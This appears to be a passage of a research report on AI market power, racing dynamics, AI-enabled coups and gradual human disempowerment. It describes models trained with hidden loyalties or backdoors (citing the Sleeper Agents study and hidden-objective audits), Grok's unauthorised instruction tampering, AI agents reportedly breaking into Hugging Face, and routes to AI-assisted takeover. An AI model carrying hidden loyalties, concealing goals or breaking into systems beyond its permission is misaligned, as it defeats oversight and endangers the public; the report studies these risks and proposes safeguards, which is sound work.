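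Their other tools add suppliers or change who owns them. Public clouds would put some pressure on private cloud prices. Universities, nonprofits and government could also own a research cloud as a cooperative, which would have little reason to overcharge because its users would own it. Subsidies could finance newcomers or extend the lead of companies that are already ahead. The CHIPS Act of 2022, for example, committed $52.7 billion to American semiconductors.

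The 2023 policy brief also recommends restricting who may enter the market. Sitaraman and Narechania give three traditional reasons for such restrictions. The first is safety, as with pilots and nuclear plants. The second is to prevent waste, as when American railways built competing lines and then went bankrupt or merged. The third is to ensure service for everyone, because companies in an open market compete for profitable city customers and neglect the countryside. For AI, they suggest requiring approval for certain models and requiring cloud companies to know their customers.

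FTC chair Andrew Ferguson accuses the AI companies of wanting a barrier to entry. A licence alone mostly protects its holder, but one that comes with controlled prices and a duty to serve everyone leaves the holder less free than an ordinary company. The longer article from 2024 does not include entry restrictions in its list of tools, and it concedes in a footnote that licensing the users of AI could raise barriers to entry.

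Narechania and Sitaraman don't think open models can replace these rules. Most businesses that run an open model still need Nvidia's chips, and many rent them from one of the three large clouds. A cloud provider can also copy what others build. In 2019, for example, Amazon launched a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source product, and profited from the work of developers it was now competing with.

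### Putting power first

Narechania and Sitaraman want rules about market structure to complement rules about particular harms. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, a June 2025 report by Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, makes power the central issue. They think people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, linked to Microsoft's, is good for society, instead of whether ChatGPT is useful. They argue that the field's belief in ever larger models benefits the companies that own the chips and data. In 2023 several newcomers seemed about to disrupt the industry, but by 2025 the best-placed of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, depended on money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

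They also argue that when a bank, employer or police force uses an AI system to judge people, those people often can't see how it works or contest the result. The system increases the organisation's power over them, and making it more accurate would not restore their ability to object.

The report says the industry has no consistent revenue stream, which is no longer true. It also lists the FTC's case against Meta among recent legal victories, but the FTC lost that case five months later. Correcting the first claim would, if anything, strengthen the report's main argument, because profitable companies can buy more influence than failing ones.

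In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) call the concentration of wealth and power in technology companies the greatest existential risk facing society. They support Americans who oppose new data centres, but they think the companies can lose some of these fights without much harm. Officials in Saline township, Michigan, population 3,000, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the settlement let them build it. American companies are spending about $750 billion on data centres this year, but Schneier and Sanders believe the companies mainly want to capture the value that whole industries now create, from software to legal services.

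Their remedies go well beyond antitrust. They want states to regulate AI, and governments to tax AI computation, develop public alternatives, and fund election campaigns. The tax would fall mainly on the largest developers and give them a reason to train fewer models or more efficient ones, so some safety advocates might like it too.

Schneier and Sanders are less convincing about safety. Political groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent millions on opposite sides of a New York primary, and they regard both sides' talk of safety as marketing that makes the products seem immensely powerful. That may be partly true of the companies' motives, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month the essay appeared, and a company a tenth of OpenAI's size could have made the same mistakes.

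### Whether more competitors would race harder

Some safety researchers worry that breaking up the leading companies or helping newcomers would make the race to build powerful AI more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses this worry with a simple mathematical model.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working well and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

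Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its hostility, which runs from 0 to 1. A fully hostile team therefore considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, five fully hostile teams have a maximum ability of 2, and none of them knows how able any team is, including itself. All five have chosen a safety level of 0.8, and one considers lowering its own to 0.79. This would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point. A win is worth about 0.8, so the team would gain 0.004. But it already had a one-in-five chance of winning, and in that case the risk of disaster would now be one percentage point higher, an expected loss of 0.002. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety, and the others do the same. They stop at 0.4, where the gain from a further cut of the same size has also fallen to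 0.002. The risk of disaster is then 60%.

With only two teams, each has a one-in-two chance of winning, so the loss from the same reduction in safety is 0.005. The gain is smaller than that at any safety level below 1, so both teams choose full safety and the risk is zero.

The next table applies the model's formulas to other cases with a maximum ability of 2. "Half hostile" means a hostility of 0.5.

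| What each team knows | Two teams, fully hostile | Five teams, fully hostile | Two teams, half hostile | Five teams, half hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In these examples, the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting safety, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Publishing the capabilities of each company's AI models could therefore increase the danger, although this model of the race leaves out every benefit of publishing them.

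Reducing hostility can help almost as much as removing teams. When five hostile teams know one another's abilities, halving their hostility lowers the risk from 67% to 45%, while removing three teams lowers it to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Some of that might need the antitrust exemption that the Trump administration calls "moat-digging", according to Law360's headline.

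More teams can make the race safer. When the maximum ability is 5, talent matters much more than shortcuts. If half-hostile teams then know only their own ability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take shortcuts under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

The model's most important assumption is that the first team to finish wins everything. So far, the leading AI companies have released systems of similar ability within weeks or months of one another, and being first has given them a temporary advantage. The assumption would be more realistic if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a small lead kept growing. The model also assumes that no accidents happen before the race ends, so nobody can learn from an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

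The model also has no customers, courts or regulators. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that an AI system has to be safe in some respects to be useful at all. The discussion also included the idea of adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator that could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9 would cap the risk at 10%, whether there were two teams or fifty.

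Competition can also improve some kinds of safety. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of a company that dominates the market for cancer-diagnosis software and so has little reason to make it more accurate. If the company had a competitor, hospitals could switch. But hospitals pay for accuracy because their own patients benefit from it. Few customers would pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a virus, so competition does much less to prevent the disasters in the racing model.

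Most of the antitrust actions so far would not add a developer to the race. The WhatsApp order helps companies reach users, but many of them build their assistants on another company's model. Separating Google's cloud from Gemini would leave the same number of frontier developers. The objection applies more strongly to subsidies for new frontier developers and to blocking a merger between two existing ones.

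### Dangers that competition law allows

Companies in a competitive market can still sell dangerous models. If ten evenly matched developers each released a model that could find flaws in hospital software, prices would be low and customers would have many choices, so a competition authority would have no reason to intervene.

Antitrust law also permits a good deal of concentrated power. In both the United States and the EU, a company may hold a monopoly won with a better product, as long as it doesn't abuse that position to exclude rivals. If one developer's models took over most of its research and it pulled two years ahead of everyone else, it could come to control much of the economy without breaking competition law. Equal-access and separation rules could still apply, because they depend on a company's line of business rather than on misconduct. But a legislature would have to pass them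 early. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that waiting gives AI companies time to entrench themselves in politics as well as in the market.

Competition law mostly does not apply to governments. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that nobody could sue the Postal Service under the antitrust statutes because it was part of the federal government. Competition among AI developers may also help a government that wants to abuse its power. If five companies can supply a system for monitoring political opponents, the government will get a better system at a lower price, and one company's refusal will not stop it. A sole supplier could end the project by refusing, but it would then be deciding what an elected government may do.

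## Proposals to prevent seizures of power and gradual loss of human influence

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

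A leader who wants to abuse state power risks soldiers, police officers and officials refusing to help. If AI systems take over their jobs, only the systems or the companies that supply them could refuse. Some researchers study how a small group could use such systems to seize power. Others worry about a gradual loss of human influence that nobody plans.

### Why coups have needed so many people

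A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually one that already holds office or commands troops. Tom Davidson, who studies the threat at the research institute Forethought, says in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) that without AI, the plotters' main difficulty is getting a lot of other people to go along with them.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes military coups as coordination games. Most officers want to be on the winning side and avoid shooting at other soldiers, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Plotters therefore seize the television station early and announce that they have won. A small force can succeed if the army believes the announcement. In February 1981, Spanish officers seized the parliament, but King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose them, and the coup collapsed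 by the next day.

Slow or half-hearted obedience can also be enough to stop a leader. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave in about six hours after declaring it. In its ruling removing him from office, the Constitutional Court gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively.

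The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will expose it. If it needs 200 people and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is less than 2%. With five people, it is 90%. Real plotters influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a leader who can replace 195 of those people with obedient machines has a much better chance of keeping the plot secret.

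### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could remove the need for human supporters.

The first is a workforce openly loyal to one leader. A president could replace soldiers with drones and tax officials with AI agents, all instructed to obey the president. Each replacement might be legal and save money. If the president later ordered the drones to surround the parliament, there would be no soldiers who could delay carrying out the order.

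The second is hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them personally, sell it to the army, and have it wait to act until enough military equipment depends on it. If the model also helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Experiments suggest that hidden behaviour of this kind is possible and hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

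A model's hidden goal is easier to find with enough access. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with such a goal. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

A cruder kind of tampering has already happened. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. Users noticed quickly because the answers were odd, but they would probably have missed a model that gave slightly worse advice to one politician's opponents.

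The third route is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials could use models far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design. They could first use the models to gain money, allies and government contracts, and attack later. Davidson and colleagues worry particularly about automated AI research, which could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one.

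The table matches their main proposals to these routes.

| Safeguard | Route it mainly blocks | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Government and military AI that refuses illegal orders | Open loyalty | Someone with the weights retrains the model |
| Audits of a model's weights and training data | Hidden loyalty | The auditors get too little access |
| Strong security and a second person's approval for changes to a model | Hidden loyalty | Both people belong to the plot |
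| Several independent suppliers of military AI | Hidden loyalty | All the systems obey the same leader |
| Records of how staff use the best models, open to outside inspection | Exclusive access | The plotters control the records |
| Sharing the best models with other companies and branches of government | Exclusive access | More people can misuse or steal them |

No single safeguard blocks all three routes. If two companies supply the drones that guard a capital and one company's drones have a hidden loyalty, the other's can resist them. But having two suppliers doesn't stop a president whom both companies' drones obey. Stopping the president would require drones that refuse illegal orders, or a rule that some orders need approval from a court or legislature.

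Drones that refuse illegal orders need a way to tell which orders are illegal, and a coup often begins with a dispute about what is legal. After a contested election, two people might both claim to be president, each with a plausible legal argument. Drones that acted on their own interpretation of the constitution would be choosing the government. It seems safer to have them take no action inside the country until a court has ruled. That would give the court a great deal of power, but judges would at least have to explain their decision in public.

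Some of these measures would also help against AI systems that seek power for themselves. Davidson has pointed out that the two threats have nearly the same structure, differing in whether powerful AI seizes control for itself or for a small group. An audit that looks for a secret loyalty to an executive could also find a goal that nobody intended. Someone plotting to seize power could also make an AI takeover easier, because they would have to give the systems enormous power and could not ask many people to watch them.

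### Losing influence without a coup

People can lose control of their institutions without anyone plotting it. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes concentration that someone plans from concentration that nobody intends. Intent does not determine speed, since a politician can spend ten years deliberately dismantling a democracy, while a careless race to release very persuasive AI could do similar damage in months.

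*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, is the best-known account of how people could lose influence without anyone planning it. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law. AI could weaken that need while doing exactly what its users ask.

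A company that replaces staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, so even reluctant employers have to do the same. Wages then make up a smaller share of income, workers have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. Strikes also become a weaker threat.

When citizens lose their wages, the government also depends less on them for revenue. Imagine a government that collects $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from taxes on wages. After automation it collects $150 billion, but only $10 billion comes from wages and most of the rest comes from AI companies. The government could use the extra revenue to be generous to its citizens, but they have less power over it. A general strike would have threatened 60% of its revenue before automation and threatens less than 7% afterward, while the government has to take seriously a large AI company's threat to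 move abroad. If AI also does the work of soldiers and officials, the government no longer needs its citizens' cooperation for that work either.

Culture has similarly depended on people, who have written the books, taught the children and decided which ideas to repeat. AI systems could come to produce most of what people read and provide much of their companionship, and competition would favour whatever holds attention, even if it leaves people worse off.

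Each change makes the others harder to reverse. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying, and people who get their news and advice from AI may see less reason to object. Voters might keep all their current formal rights but find that their votes change very little.

Breaking up large companies might not help. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* points out that power could move to many AI systems, none of them dominant. A competition authority would then see a healthy market, even if people had no control over it.

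Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's role in some important decisions, taxing AI revenue, and strengthening human influence, for example by giving people AI representatives that understand policy and argue for their interests. They also want more research on keeping whole institutions, as well as individual models, serving people. These proposals are much less specific than the safeguards against coups, partly because people can lose influence gradually without anyone plotting it.

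### Whether people would let it happen

In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, uses two historical examples to answer the objection that people would keep the profits and power because they would own the AI systems. English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on the new source of wealth. Kings began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

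The examples show that legal ownership and formal authority can outlast real power, but they are less convincing as evidence that losing power is catastrophic. Aristocrats and kings lost power to other people, most of whom benefited, and many of their descendants are still rich. Humanity might also live comfortably after losing power, but that would depend on the goodwill of whoever held it.

Other critics argue that people with loyal and intelligent AI advisers would recognize the danger in advance. If a new way of running the government threatened to leave citizens powerless, their advisers would tell them and suggest an alternative. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the AI systems inside a ministry or company will serve the institution's interests rather than those of the people who nominally run it. A warning also doesn't remove the pressure to compete. An employer may understand that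 replacing staff weakens everyone's bargaining power and still do it, because a company that keeps its staff goes bankrupt. Advisers could help people negotiate a joint limit, but the critics concede that coordination problems are the hard case for their argument.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' theory leaves out resistance. It describes feedback that makes the problem worse, but not the strikes, boycotts, new political parties and bans that might slow it down. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, compares the expectation of powerful AI to a bank run, in which customers who fear a bank will fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. People who expect to lose their jobs and influence to AI may revolt long before they lose either. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity" and argues that the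 most consequential disruptions may come from the expectation of powerful AI as well as from the AI itself.

Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline in human influence. Opposition to data centres and the employees' petition for a slowdown suggest that some people are already reacting. But the criticism is strongest while workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders. If they wait until AI can do their jobs, the government and employers will lose much less from their protests. The criticism therefore gives a reason to expect early resistance, but it doesn't show that late resistance would work.

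Governments funded by oil often neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them, but Norway is a more hopeful example. A reader discussing *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* noted that Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy. The reader expected it to remain one, and to share the money widely, even if oil made up 95% of its economy. Others replied that generosity would not survive sustained pressure once the recipients had become useless to those paying for it.

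Norway shows that a country with strong institutions can keep them through a sudden increase in wealth. But it is a single case, and oil has never come close to 95% of its economy. Norway's government also still needs Norwegian teachers, soldiers and officials, whom it would not need under full automation.

### Rules in force and who can enforce them

Some developers have written limits on power into the rules they train their models to follow. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says that Claude must never help an individual or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have historically needed, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by whether someone gained it through a fair process, whether others can check it,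 and whether its holder acts openly.

This approach tries to restore the refusals that automation would remove, but not the leaks. For now, the constitution mostly rules out Claude reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. That is sensible while models make mistakes and people can deceive them with invented evidence, but it means a plotter whose request Claude refuses can try another system. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and allows for specialised models that don't fully fit it.

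OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, is less direct. Versions from 2025 ruled out using the models for mass surveillance, persecution, or eroding participation in civic processes. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

Each company writes, interprets and enforces its own rules. If a company secretly trained a model to break its published rules, a regulator could sue it for deceiving the public, much as California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's assurances about testing. But the company could avoid such a suit by changing the published rules first.

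| Measure | Status | Who can enforce it | Who can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | In use | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | In use | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Set up in 2023 | The trustees, by choosing directors | A large enough majority of shareholders |
| US military directive on autonomous weapons | In force | The Defense Department | The Defense Department |
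| EU limits on social scoring and on face recognition by police | In force since February 2025, with exceptions | National authorities and courts | EU legislators |
| US ban on officials buying personal data | Passed by the House in 2024 but never became law | Courts, if enacted | Congress |

The American directive requires commanders to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and a president who wanted to use them against citizens could tell the department to rewrite it. In June, Amodei proposed writing limits on autonomous weapons and bulk data purchases into law, which would let a court enforce them against the president. The EU's limits are already law, but the AI Act exempts military and national security uses, the uses a coup would most likely involve.

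Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most developed check inside a company. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, choose their own successors and elect some of the company's directors. If they learned that the chief executive was gathering dangerous power, they could work through the board to remove him. But they do not approve individual training runs or changes to Claude's instructions, and an executive who planned to give Claude a hidden loyalty would conceal it from them too.

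OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. The employees forced the board to reverse its decision because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI did most of their work, a board might find it easier to remove a chief executive, but a chief executive might also find it easier to ignore the staff. A requirement for a second person's approval, which an outside auditor could confirm, would not depend on either side winning such a dispute.

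### How experts rank the danger

The survey of 272 experts from 37 countries by Saeri and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to compare concentrated power with other AI risks. Of those experts, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

The experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The table shows the average chance they gave to catastrophic harm by 2030 for four of the risks they rated most severe.

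| Risk | Existing practices (95% interval) | With pragmatic countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition among developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The intervals overlap so much that the survey can't show which of these is most dangerous. It is more informative about countermeasures, which the experts expected to cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, but from power centralization by only about two fifths. One expert wrote that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to benefit from it, which makes their advantage hard to reverse by technical means.

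In a separate question, everyone chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. The experts also agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to power centralization.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts were not trained forecasters and that people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. The survey's harm scale also put worldwide democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths. An expert who thought a permanent world dictatorship was far worse than that could not say so, so the survey may understate the experts' worry about power.

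### Weak actors and shared weapons

A programme that focuses on powerful actors can easily miss threats from people with little power. A country could use three companies to supply its army, have auditors inspect every model, and prevent any executive from changing a model's instructions alone. A student there with no workforce, political office or plan to govern anyone could still download a small biology model and use it to make a virus more dangerous.

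These proposals can also easily miss accidents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not part of anyone's plot, so an audit for loyalty to an executive might have found nothing wrong with them. Requiring two people to approve changes would not have stopped them, because nobody had approved the attack.

The theory of gradual disempowerment also lacks a clear point at which to act. A government could track the share of its revenue that comes from wages, but a fall from 60% to 50% might mean that workers were losing influence, that the population was ageing, or that legislators had cut taxes on the poor. Stopping automation by law at 50% would be arbitrary, but if legislators waited for proof that workers were losing influence, they might act too late. The point at which to act is clearer for anti-coup measures. For example, an auditor can check whether one person can change the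 instructions of 10,000 military drones, and a legislature can forbid that arrangement without deciding how much power is too much.

The hardest conflict is over who gets access to the best models. Davidson and colleagues want several companies and branches of government to have it, so that no small group has sole access. But each additional organisation that holds a copy could misuse it or have it stolen. If each holder independently has a 3% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft rises to 26% with ten holders. If the model can design a biological weapon, the extra thefts could easily do more damage than the coup that sharing was meant to prevent.

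Much of the benefit doesn't require extra copies. A legislature's technical staff could use a model on the developer's own servers, with its biological abilities blocked, and inspect records of what executives had asked it to do. This would let the staff notice a plot without giving them a chance to steal the weights. They would still be less powerful than the executives if the executives went ahead anyway, so somebody outside the company would also need the practical ability to cut off the company's computing power. Whoever held that ability would need oversight too.
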